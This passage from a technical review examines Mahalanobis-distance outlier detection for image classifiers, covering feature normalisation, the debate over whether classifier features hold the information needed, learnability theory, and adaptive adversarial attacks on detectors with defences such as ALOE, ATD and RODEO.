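Normalisation also brings the features closer to the assumed model, though they still do not fit it. The covariance mismatch for SwinV2-B fell from 0.26 to 0.12. At a TPR of 95%, the detector wrongly rejects 2,500 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. These came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after it. If every image were equally likely to be rejected, they would come from about 920 classes, so a large imbalance remains.

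### Models that normalisation does not help

ViT-B-augreg is one of the three exceptions, with an FPR that rose from 25.7% to 28.3%. The name "augreg" refers to a carefully chosen combination of data augmentation (altering training images) and regularisation (limiting overfitting). The model's feature lengths vary little and do not correlate with the Mahalanobis score, so normalisation has no problem to correct. Müller and Hein do not explain why normalisation makes detection worse. It may discard useful information in the small differences in length. The larger ViT-L-augreg also got worse, with its FPR rising from 21.0% to 23.9%.

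ViT-B-augreg2 has the same architecture as the first model and started from the same pretrained network, but it was fine-tuned with a different learning rate and augmentation. It is slightly more accurate, yet its FPR with the plain score is 54.2%, more than double the first model's 25.7%. Fine-tuning alone can therefore determine whether the plain score works. Normalisation lowers ViT-B-augreg2's FPR to 38.2%, still well above the first model's, so feature length accounts for only part of the difference.

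For ResNet-50, the third exception, normalisation lowered the FPR on near-OOD images from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised it on far-OOD images from 32.2% to 43.0%. Normalisation thus probably removed information about far outliers that was contained in the lengths of this network's features.

Findings also differ on how well normalisation works as models grow. *MaRS* (2026) reports that the normalised score generally did worse on base-size transformers than on small ones, and suggests that the larger covariance matrix was harder to estimate. Müller and Hein found the opposite for several model families. For DeiT3 models pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the FPR fell from 42.4% for the small size to 32.5% for base and 30.1% for large. They had more than a million training images for estimating each covariance matrix, which may have avoided the problem.

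### Choosing how much of the length to keep

Janiak and colleagues treat normalisation as a matter of degree. They divide each feature vector by a power β of its length:

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

The new length is ‖z‖^(1−β). With β = 0 the features stay as they are, and with β = 1 they all have length 1. For two vectors with lengths 10 and 20, β = 0.5 reduces the difference, giving lengths of about 3.2 and 4.5. A negative β increases the difference, and β = 2 reverses their order, giving lengths of 0.1 and 0.05.

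The best β varied widely between models and between outlier sets. To choose β without using outliers, Janiak and colleagues looked for a property of normal features that predicts detection performance, and chose the product m·|s|. The first factor, m, is the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of the features, computed from each normal image's 50 nearest neighbours and averaged over the images.

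The second factor describes how quickly the within-class variances shrink from largest to smallest. It is measured by fitting a straight line, log λᵢ = a + s·i, to the logarithms of the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the within-class covariance. A slope s of −0.01 means that each variance is about 1% smaller than the one before. Across models with unscaled features, lower m·|s| was associated with better detection.

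For each model, they then computed m·|s| at a range of β values between −2 and 2. The curve usually rises to a peak and falls again, though for some models it dips instead. Their rule selects the peak or dip that differs most from the average of the curve's two ends. On 12 transformer models, the average FPR at 95% TPR over five outlier sets was:

| Score | Original features (β = 0) | Length 1 (β = 1) | β chosen from normal data |
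|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 37.2% | 36.1% | 35.8% |

The chosen β improves on full normalisation by less than a point on average, but it can avoid the harm that normalisation does to some models. For a vision transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet, full normalisation raised the FPR from 35.7% to 38.7%, while the chosen β kept it at 35.8%. For a CLIP model, full normalisation lowered the FPR from 33.5% to 27.8%, and the chosen β lowered it to 26.4%. The best β also depends on the outliers, so no rule that uses only normal data can always find it.

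The rule is also hard to reconcile with the correlation that motivated it. Across models, low m·|s| correlates with good detection, but for most models the rule sets β where m·|s| peaks. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation across models need not determine the best β for a single model. The rule's success therefore supports the rule, but it isn't evidence that lowering m·|s| improves detection.

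They offer a partial explanation by splitting the squared distance into two factors. If δ = z − μ is the deviation from the class mean and pᵢ is the share of its squared length along direction i, then

D²(z) = ‖δ‖² × (p₁/λ₁ + p₂/λ₂ + … + p_d/λ_d)

The first factor is the size of the deviation. The second, which Janiak and colleagues call the stretch, depends on the deviation's direction. Suppose 99% of the squared deviation lies along directions with variance 1 and the other 1% along a direction with variance 0.01. The stretch is 0.99 + 1 = 1.99, so the 1% roughly doubles the score. Rotating the deviations or changing the variances altered the spread of the stretch as the formula predicts. In real features, size and stretch often partly offset each other, so Janiak and colleagues do not expect any single geometric number to predict how well detection works for every model.

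### Whether tighter classes help

Several recent studies connect detection to neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The features of each class gather closely around their mean, and the class means move to equal distances from one another. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, argue that a normal image should then be close to one class mean and far from all the others, whereas an outlier's distances should be more alike. They add the variance of the distances across classes to the normalised Mahalanobis score:

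score(x) = −minᵢ Dᵢ²(x) + α · Varᵢ[Dᵢ²(x)]

For example, squared distances of 10, 100, 100, 100 and 100 have a variance of 1,296. If the nearest distance is 60 instead of 10, the variance falls to 256. The average FPR over three ImageNet models was 62.9% for the plain Mahalanobis score, 47.4% with normalised features, and 44.7% with both normalised features and the variance term. The gain from normalisation agrees with Müller and Hein's results. The variance term lowered the FPR by less, and Kim and Yoon chose its weight α using a validation set that contained outliers. The variance alone had an AUROC of only 59.9%.

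The variance term raised the AUROC by 1.2 points on ResNet-50 and Swin-B but only 0.3 on ViT-B. Kim and Yoon attribute the smaller gain to the number of features, since a thousand equally spaced class means require at least 999 dimensions and ViT-B has 768. This explanation fits the theory, but the three models also differ in other ways, so these results cannot confirm it.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports that making classes tighter can worsen outlier detection. Ray trained a CIFAR-10 network with and without centre loss, a penalty on the distance between an image's features and the centre of its class. The penalty improved classification accuracy but lowered the average AUROC for detecting outliers from 94.8% to 93.7%. Ray suggests that overly tight clusters distort the covariance. However, the detector combined the Mahalanobis distance with two other measures through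 a small network trained on photos of real house numbers, which were also one of the three test sets. The one-point difference is therefore weak evidence about the Mahalanobis score itself, but it is a reason not to assume that tighter classes improve detection.

### What surveys of models can establish

The most reliable results above come from changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. Müller and Hein tested the same models on the same images with and without normalising the features, so normalisation must have caused the improvement. A correlation across their 44 models would be weaker evidence, because the models differ in architecture, size, pretraining data and fine-tuning. Many also belong to the same families, so they are not independent. Janiak and colleagues examined about a dozen geometric measures, and with so many candidates, some may correlate with detection performance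 by chance.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) removed some of these differences by comparing 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet with different methods. It tested 21 detectors on each version. The kind of outlier explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of training method and detector explained another 21%, more than either did alone. Some detectors worked best on the standard ResNet-50, on which researchers usually develop them, and did worse when other training methods changed the features. A ranking of detectors on one model is therefore poor evidence of their ranking on another.

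The study also found that average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to the standard model's 76.2% and then declined slightly, contrary to the common belief that better classifiers are better for detection. Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, including the relative Mahalanobis distance, for models trained in unusual ways. The study's design rules out architecture as an explanation, but each training method still changes several things at once. The study provides less evidence about transformers, which it examined only in a preliminary test.

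Predicting results on new models is a stricter test of a correlation. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used eight measures of neural collapse to predict a shortlist of good detectors. They fitted the predictor on one architecture, VGG-13, and applied it unchanged to another, ResNet-18. Compared with always using the best single detector, the shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80%. They also found that detectors based on class means or decision boundaries performed better as features collapsed further, in contrast to Ray's result.

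This shows that the geometry of normal features helps predict which detectors will work, at least for these two convolutional networks and training sets no larger than Tiny ImageNet. However, the calculation scores the shortlist by its best detector in each test, and an engineer without outliers to test on would still have to guess which detector that is.

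## Tests of whether features hold the needed information

A detector can miss an outlier because the features lack the information that distinguishes it from normal data, or because the score uses that information poorly. AUROC and FPR do not distinguish these causes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) separated them by training a second classifier on known outliers. They argued from the results that detecting outliers with a classifier trained only on normal data is "a wholly misspecified enterprise".

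### The "wrong questions" argument

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features are from those of the training images. Users want to know whether the input comes from a different distribution, which this distance does not always show. For example, training a network to tell cars from trucks does not reward features that distinguish either from a dog. If a dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars, its distance to the truck class is small.

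Softmax confidence has a similar problem, since it measures uncertainty about the label. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and confidence is low, even though the photographs are in-distribution. When Li and colleagues used scores based on the classifier's output to separate such photographs from real outliers, the AUROC was only about 60%.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is an outlier is proportional to

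p(x | outlier) / p(x)

where p(x) is the density of all inputs at x. The Mahalanobis score estimates how dense the normal data are, but nothing in the training data determines the numerator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature that has mean 0 for normal inputs, mean 2 for outliers and variance 1 for both. The squared distance from 0, which comes from the correct model of the normal data, has an AUROC of 85.5%. Simply treating larger values as more suspicious gives 92.1%.

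To use that second score, a designer has to know which side the outliers are on. If their mean were −2, the score's AUROC would be 7.9%, while the squared distance would still achieve 85.5%. Distance is therefore a compromise for when the designer doesn't know where the outliers will be.

### Splitting the error into parts

Li and colleagues examined the final features of four ImageNet classifiers, two ResNets and two vision transformers. The outliers came from ImageNet-OOD (photographs of classes outside ImageNet's thousand), Textures and iNaturalist (photographs of wild species). For each combination they compared three results:

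1. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score on all the features.
2. Its AUROC on a reduced set of directions. They pooled normal and outlier features, found the directions with the highest variance (the principal components), and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever worked best.
3. The AUROC of an "Oracle", a linear classifier trained to separate normal features from outlier features and tested on new examples of both.

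They attribute the gap between the Oracle's AUROC and 100% to indistinguishable features, and the improvement from the first result to the second to irrelevant features. For instance, if the first AUROC were 75%, the second 87% and the Oracle's 92%, indistinguishable features would account for 8 points of error, irrelevant features for 12 and other causes for 5.

Keeping only the best components raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the transformers, this nearly closed the gap to the Oracle. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to remove irrelevant directions without using outliers, gave the transformers little or no improvement.

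The useful components also differed between outlier sets. For the smaller transformer, keeping the 32 components chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD images but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist images. Selecting features for one expected kind of outlier may therefore weaken the detector against others.

Random variation in irrelevant features can hide a shift in the useful ones, as in the earlier example with 500 uninformative directions. A linear classifier trained on outliers can learn to ignore that variation, but the Mahalanobis score weights every direction by its variance alone.

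*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) proves a general version of this for Gaussian data in which outliers have a shifted mean and the same covariance. After whitening, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC depends on the size of the shift but not on its direction. Without outliers to train on, the detector cannot give the useful direction more weight.

The 10-point gain may not be due entirely to knowledge of the outliers. Principal components are chosen for high variance rather than for how well they separate the two groups, so the procedure also discards low-variance directions, which can help by itself. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced a ResNet-50's covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which reduces the weight of low-variance directions, the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily even though the model fitted the normal data less well. Repeating the component test with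 directions computed from normal images alone would separate the two effects.

Discarding low-variance directions does not always help either. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that these directions carried most of the signal for detecting house numbers. Janiak and colleagues found that a vision transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet detected outliers best when they kept mainly the low-variance directions of its features.

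### A classifier that had never needed to recognise dogs

Li and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on only the aeroplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It classified them with 95% accuracy. With dogs as outliers, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

In a plot of the first two principal components, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. This fits the explanation that the network learned features that separate animals from vehicles and did not need ones that separate cats from dogs. However, dogs and cats might differ along directions the plot does not show. Training a linear classifier to separate the dog features from the cat features, as in the ImageNet tests, would show whether the information was missing from the features or present but unused.

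The experiment is also close to a worst case. With three classes, one of them very similar to the outliers, the network could classify almost perfectly using few features. A classifier trained on many breeds of dog and cat would need finer features.

### Whether the linear classifier is a true ceiling

The Oracle can only use a flat boundary through feature space, while the Mahalanobis score gives curved ones, so the Oracle's remaining error is not necessarily a limit for all feature-based methods. Li and colleagues describe the Oracle as a proxy for the best possible detector, but they go too far when they also call this error irreducible and state that no feature-based method can remove it.

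Suppose a single feature has mean 0 for normal inputs, mean 5 for half the outliers and mean −5 for the other half, with variance 1 around each mean. A linear score can flag either high or low values, but not both, so its AUROC is 50%. By the Oracle's measure, normal inputs and outliers would therefore be indistinguishable, even though the squared distance from 0 separates them with an AUROC above 99.9%.

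The best possible score is the ratio of outlier density to in-distribution density. Its logarithm is linear in the features if both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, because the quadratic terms cancel, as they do when Gaussian classes with a shared covariance yield a softmax. ImageNet's in-distribution data consist of a thousand classes, so there is little reason to expect this condition to hold.

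The Oracle also uses only the final features. Each layer can discard information that later layers cannot recover, so two inputs with the same final features may still differ at an inner layer. Lee and colleagues' full detector uses inner layers, which often detected outliers better than the final layer did.

The error from indistinguishable features is thus probably smaller than reported. If a non-linear detector could do better than the Oracle, the Mahalanobis score falls even further short of what the features allow, so its gap to the Oracle is a minimum estimate of the useful information it does not use.

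Balachandran measured this gap on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as outliers. A linear classifier trained to separate the two datasets by their features reached an AUROC of 95.3%. The better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores reached only 63.5% on the same features, so most of the error came from lacking information about which feature differences distinguish the outliers.

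Gaps this large were unusual. In a separate set of image, text and document tests, a linear classifier typically beat the best detector by 2 to 10 percentage points on near outliers, and by only 0.1 points when separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. This comparison is less direct because the linear classifier used 77 measurements of how a transformer's features change when parts of it are switched off, while the Mahalanobis score used the features themselves. In one test on news articles, the Mahalanobis score beat the linear classifier, at 94.0% against 91.8%, but because their inputs differed, this is not clear evidence against the linear ceiling.

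A mistake in the benchmark can also produce a large gap between a linear classifier and the Mahalanobis score. In one document test, Balachandran found that the supposed outliers, office memos, were a class used to fit both the network and the detector. The linear classifier separated memos from the other documents perfectly, while the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 55.5% because it correctly rated memos as in-distribution. After retraining without memos, the linear classifier reached 98.5% and the Mahalanobis score 93.7%.

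### When outlier detection can be learned at all

The experiments above concern particular networks. Learning theory asks whether any algorithm could succeed, given unlimited normal data. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, set up the problem as follows. The learner receives n labelled examples from a normal distribution and none from the outlier distribution. Test inputs then come from a mixture in which an unknown share α are outliers, so a rule h has the expected error

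R(h) = (1 − α) R_normal(h) + α R_outlier(h)

R_normal is a rule's error on normal inputs, and R_outlier is the share of outliers it accepts. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm works for every pair of distributions under consideration, getting as close as desired to the best available rule as n grows.

Fang and colleagues proved that a learner trained only on normal data cannot always approach the lowest possible error if every pair of normal and outlier distributions is allowed. The difficulty comes from overlap, where the same input could be either normal or an outlier. In the extreme case, the two distributions are identical, and the best rule accepts everything if outliers are rare and rejects everything if they are common. Its error is the smaller of α, the share of outliers, and 1 − α. The learner cannot tell which rule to use because it cannot estimate α from normal data alone.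 If it accepts everything when α is 0.9, its error is 90%, while rejecting everything would give 10%.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved a similar result for AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on the share of outliers. In the earlier example with outliers centred on either 2 or −2, a score designed for one side reaches an AUROC of 92.1% on that side, but no score can exceed 85.5% on an equal mixture of the two, so no score is best for every possible set of outliers.

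Even if outliers never overlap with normal inputs, a learner may be unable to detect them. Suppose normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 except for one tiny gap, and all the outliers lie in that gap. If the gap can be arbitrarily narrow, the learner can't tell from any finite sample where it is or whether it exists. It may accept every outlier if it accepts inputs that fall between its examples, but it will reject most normal inputs if it doesn't.

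Fang and colleagues proved a version of this for rules of limited complexity, such as neural networks of a fixed size. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended it to rules of any complexity. They also disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper that detection is learnable whenever a set of rules simple enough for ordinary classification contains a perfect rule.

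More specific assumptions make detection possible. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two standards. The weaker one lets the number of examples needed depend on the unknown distribution, while the stricter one requires a single number that suffices for every distribution allowed.

| Assumption | Learnable by the weaker standard | Learnable by the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
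| A gap of known minimum width between normal inputs and outliers | Yes | If the normal region also has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and a normal or outlier density with a known limit on how abruptly it changes | Yes | If the normal region also has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and a normal region without holes or dents (a convex region) | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
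| The same, with normal inputs spread over the region and not concentrated on its edge | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

If no outlier lies within a known distance τ of any normal input, a detector can safely accept everything within τ of a training example. With enough examples, these accepted areas cover nearly all the normal data.

Fang and colleagues also show that if only finitely many normal distributions are possible and inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when one rule can be nearly optimal both for the normal data and for every outlier distribution that might accompany them. If normal and outlier data don't overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite, a large enough neural network can also learn the task. Digital images meet the finiteness condition, but even a small CIFAR-10 image has 256^3,072 possible values, so the guarantee isn't useful in practice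 without further assumptions.

None of the positive results automatically applies to the Mahalanobis detector. The detector accepts everything in an ellipsoid around each class mean, including any empty areas, whereas the method for a known gap accepts only points near actual examples. A gap between images also does not guarantee a gap between their features, since a network can map images of a cat and a dog to nearly the same point.

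The impossibility results rule out an algorithm that works for every permitted pair of distributions, but they do not imply failure on any particular task. Real images may be much easier than the worst case, which Garov and Chaudhuri suggest is one reason detectors work in practice.

### Which parts of the critique survive

Better features can remove much of the error. In Ren and colleagues' tests, the Mahalanobis score separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 far better on a pretrained and fine-tuned transformer than on a network trained from scratch. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps, because the network learns more varied features. The failure on dogs therefore suggests a problem with narrow training and does not show that all classifiers lack the necessary features.

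The problem persists in larger models. Li and colleagues tested ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. Its Oracle fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, although a non-linear classifier might have done better. The best ordinary detector scored well below the Oracle, and using outliers to select components recovered much of the difference.

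Some of the improvement from pretraining may also come from the models having seen the outlier classes before. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, on which several of the best models had been pretrained. Li and colleagues observed that these models were much better at detecting outliers, though their classification accuracy barely changed. Such a model can be useful, but its result is weak evidence of how well it would detect classes that are new to it.

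A detector can also be useful without catching every kind of outlier. Across the 44 ImageNet models in Müller and Hein's tests, the plain Mahalanobis score wrongly accepted an average of 42.5% of outliers when the threshold was set to accept 95% of normal inputs. This was about ten percentage points less than softmax confidence. If 50 of 1,000 inputs were such outliers, the score would flag about 29 of them and 48 normal inputs, and the share of outliers among accepted inputs would fall from 5% to about 2.3%. That may be worthwhile if a person can check the flagged inputs, but acceptance is still weak evidence that an input is normal.

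The alternatives also depend on what the designer expects. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "outlier" class of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They also found that generative models, which learn the distribution of normal images directly, can fail badly. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet could not reliably detect images from the Textures dataset.

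Any method trained only on normal data therefore lacks information about outliers, and using a classifier's features adds the risk that training has discarded relevant differences. Both criticisms are valid, as is the finding that the most useful features depend on the outliers. But distance from the normal data is a reasonable score when outliers could lie in any direction, so the claim that the whole approach is misconceived is too strong. In the one-feature example with outliers equally likely on either side, distance is the best possible score.

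## Tests in which the attacker knows the detector

Distance from the normal data is a reasonable score when outliers could lie in any direction, but an attacker can choose the direction. An attacker who knows that a system measures distances in feature space can search for an altered image whose features stay close to a class mean.

### What an adequate test requires

Testers first have to specify what the attacker knows. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, distinguish attackers who know the classifier but nothing about the detector from attackers who know both completely. An attacker between these two knows the type of detector but not its fitted values, such as the class means and the covariance matrix. Fixed attacks test the detector only against attackers who know nothing about it.

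The test also has to measure joint success, meaning the share of altered images that both fool the classifier and pass the detector, because the two separate rates do not determine it. Suppose an attacker alters 100 images, of which 90 get the wrong label and 80 trigger the detector. Of the 20 images that pass, between 10 and 20 are mislabelled, so the joint success rate is between 10% and 20%.

Finally, the attack has to be strong enough. If it finds no image that succeeds, the system may be robust or the search may have been poor. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test of the attack. The evaluator modifies the system so that a successful adversarial example certainly exists, then runs the same attack on it. An attack that fails to find one is too weak to support a claim that the original system is robust.

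To plant the example, they keep the network's feature layers and, for each test image, replace the final layer with a new two-class layer. They train this layer to separate slightly altered copies of the image from copies altered by the full perturbation budget, so every copy in the second group is an adversarial example within the budget.

A system with a detector needs two versions of this check. In the regular test, the planted examples also pass the detector, so the attack should find an image that changes the label without raising an alarm. But an attack that ignores the detector might still pass this test, because a detector designed for the original task may rarely react to the artificial one. The inverted test reverses the detector's decision, so the attack has to find an image that does raise an alarm. An attack that passes both tests is probably taking the detector into account.

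Zimmermann and colleagues applied their checks to the published evaluations of 13 defences, three of which were detectors, and 11 evaluations failed. In one of these, the attack ignored the detector and found only 26% of the planted examples in the regular test and 63% in the inverted test. The defence's robust accuracy, roughly the share of attacked images on which the attacker fails, was 99% in the original evaluation but below 12% under an attack that passed the checks.

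Most of the 13 defences were already known to be broken, so these results do not show how common weak evaluations are. A flawed evaluation can also pass the checks. One passed because the error was in how the researchers used the attack, which they aimed at the classifier's own predictions instead of the true labels. Another passed because the planted examples were so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

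### The 2018 test with garbage images

The original paper on the Mahalanobis detector included, in an appendix, a test in which the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. Lee and colleagues used the 34-layer ResNet to generate images that minimise the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen CIFAR-10 class. They did this once with only the penultimate features and once with the features at the end of every block. The resulting images, which they called garbage images, looked like random noise, but the classifier gave them the chosen label.

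Lee and colleagues then measured how well four detectors separated these images from real CIFAR-10 test images. The Mahalanobis detector did better than softmax confidence, ODIN and local intrinsic dimensionality in both versions, and the small change to the input helped considerably. The appendix plots the results but gives no detection rates in its text. They concluded that their method is robust to such attacks.

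The test supports much less than that. A garbage image has no correct label and does not resemble anything, so a person would notice it at once. The usual threat is an altered real image, such as a stop sign that still looks like a stop sign to people, and the test included no such images. Beating three other detectors also doesn't show that the detector resists the attack, since all four could have missed most of the images.

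The search was probably weak too. It had no perturbation budget, so every ordinary photograph of the chosen class was a possible solution. The classifier labels most of these photographs correctly and the detector accepts 95% of normal images, so some must pass both. To the extent that the detector caught the garbage images, the search had failed to find these solutions. By the logic of Zimmermann and colleagues' checks, such a failure is better evidence of a weak attack than of a strong detector.

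### From 100% detection to none

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, more directly tests an attacker who takes the Mahalanobis distance into account. Unlike standard adversarial examples, Borji's images have large, clearly visible changes that make them hard for people to recognise but leave the classifier's original, correct label in place. The danger is that the system remains confident about an image that no longer shows anything recognisable.

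The main experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with thresholds that reject 5% of unaltered images. When the attacker ignored the detector, the Mahalanobis score flagged 100% of the altered images, while softmax confidence flagged none. The Mahalanobis score flagged 0% when the attacker took the distance into account. The classifier still kept its label on at least 99% of the images, and the changes were as large as before.

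Borji also fitted a second Mahalanobis detector on data the attacker had not used, and it failed in the same way. The attacker therefore needed to know the type of detector but not its exact means and covariance matrix. This is plausible because two large samples of normal images give similar estimates of both. The attacker still had full access to the classifier and would not have known the features without it.

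Detectors with a tied covariance and detectors with a separate covariance per class all fell to 0% at both layers tested. The version with separate covariances had seemed to resist at first, but only because its threshold was set on the same images used to fit its covariance matrices. At that threshold, it rejected 77% of new, unaltered images. A detector can look robust by rejecting nearly everything, so researchers have to set the threshold on normal images they did not use for fitting.

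On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis score flagged only 43% to 50% of the images even when the attacker did not try to evade it. The perfect result on the ResNet therefore depended partly on that network.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to ordinary adversarial examples, which usually involve much smaller changes. The changes here had an L2 size of about 12, which for a CIFAR-10 image is a typical change of about 0.22 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. A common limit for standard attacks is 8/255, or about 0.03. A larger change gives the attacker more freedom to control the features, although Borji's attacker also had to keep the change large. In a pilot, five participants recognised only 9% of images with changes of about this size, but those images came from the attack that ignored the detector, and changes of equal size may not affect people equally.

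Yun and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on their own detectors, using standard adversarial examples. Their results support the same conclusion, though less consistently.

### Attacks on outlier detection

An attacker can also target the outlier detector, without needing to change the classifier's label. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples involving a self-driving car. In the first, the detector accepts a slightly altered mailbox as normal, so the classifier may label it a stop sign and the car brakes for no reason. In the second, the detector rejects a slightly altered stop sign as an outlier, and the car fails to stop.

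They attacked normal images and outliers together with a budget of 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The table gives averages over six outlier sets for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | AUROC without attack | AUROC under attack | FPR at 95% TPR without attack | FPR at 95% TPR under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 91.6% | 10.3% | 51.7% | 100.0% |
| ODIN | 93.9% | 28.5% | 25.8% | 93.5% |
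| Mahalanobis | 88.5% | 32.5% | 31.0% | 89.8% |

The attack pushed the AUROCs of all three detectors far below 50%, which means they usually scored outliers as more normal than normal images. The Mahalanobis detector did slightly better than the other two on this test but slightly worse on traffic signs, where its AUROC fell from 98.3% to 70.5%.

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, repeated this kind of test with the larger budget of 8/255. They also measured what happens when the attacker alters only one of the two groups. These are average AUROCs over eight outlier sets, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data:

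| Detector | No attack | Normal images altered | Outliers altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| Vision transformer, relative Mahalanobis | 95.1% | 42.7% | 44.6% | 2.5% |

The last column is the worst case because the attacker alters both normal images and outliers to make them harder to tell apart, which in effect doubles the change the attacker can make. Someone who only wants to get outliers past the detector has no reason to alter normal images, so the third column is a better guide to that threat. Even in that column, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score on the transformer fell from almost perfect on unaltered images to chance, so the transformer's good features gave no protection.

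Tests of robust outlier detection also define a correct answer differently from Lee and colleagues' framework. Chen and colleagues argue that a small change does not alter what an image shows, so the detector should accept a slightly altered stop sign as in-distribution. A detector of adversarial examples should flag the same image if the change has fooled the classifier. One score with one threshold cannot both accept and flag the image. Accepting it is the better choice only if the classifier still labels it correctly, so a designer has to decide what the detector should flag before choosing how to test it.

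### Training a detector to resist attacks

The main defense against these attacks is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. Ordinary adversarial training uses only images from the normal classes. Chen and colleagues added attacked outliers from a large collection of web images and trained the network to assign them equal probability across all classes. With their method, ALOE, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was still 91.3% under the 1/255 attack, compared with 98.3% without an attack. But the FPR at 95% TPR rose from 5.5% to 54.0%, so at that threshold the detector accepted more than half of the attacked outliers.

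ALOE did much worse in Azizmalayeri and colleagues' tests. With softmax confidence as the score, its AUROC fell from 84.3% to 28.7% when attacks altered both groups by up to 8/255, even though the team had trained it for that budget. The two studies used different outlier sets, so the budget may not explain the whole gap, but a claim of robustness still means little without a stated budget.

They also found a defence that had originally been tested only against attacks on the classifier. Its detection AUROC was 81.3% when such an attack altered the normal images, but 54.4% when the attack targeted the detector. Their own method, ATD, trains a separate detector on features from a robust network, using attacked normal images, attacked outliers and artificial outlier features. Its AUROC was 94.3% without an attack and 69.3% when both the normal images and the outliers were attacked.

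*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) focuses on how to choose training outliers. If they are too far from the normal inputs, the detector misses more of the outliers that appear in use. Suppose a single feature has mean 0 for normal inputs and mean 4 for the outliers that will appear in use, with variance 1 for both, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5. If the training outliers also have mean 4, the best boundary is at 2, and the attacker succeeds with 6.7% of each group. If the training outliers have mean 6, the boundary moves to 3, and the attacker succeeds with only 0.6% of normal inputs but 30.9% of the outliers that appear in use.

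RODEO therefore creates outliers close to the normal data, in four steps:

1. It finds words related to each class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw".
2. An image generator alters normal images until they match these words.
3. A filter removes results that still look like the normal class.
4. A classifier trains on attacked versions of the normal images and the generated outliers, with an extra class for outliers. The output for that class is the detection score.

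Mirzaei and colleagues tested the method with a budget of 8/255, altering both normal images and outliers. The table gives average AUROCs:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, softmax confidence | 99.5% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 69.1% | 87.7% | 54.8% |
| RODEO | 93.2% | 69.5% | 88.1% | 64.7% |

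RODEO is far more robust than the undefended transformer. It is about ten points better than ATD on CIFAR-100, but RODEO and ATD are nearly tied on CIFAR-10. Two other strong attacks gave nearly the same results for RODEO, so those results are less likely to be due to a weak search. At an AUROC of 69.5%, an attacked outlier still looks more normal than an attacked normal image in about three of ten pairs.

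RODEO withstands attacks better than the transformer but detects outliers less accurately on unaltered data. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, the transformer's AUROC was 99.5% and RODEO's was 93.2%. The gap is wider when the outliers are classes held out from the same dataset, where the transformer scored 96.8% and RODEO 79.6%, although under attack they scored 1.6% and 62.7%. The transformer's pretraining may explain some of the difference, but Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off and report that RODEO does better on unaltered images without adversarial training.

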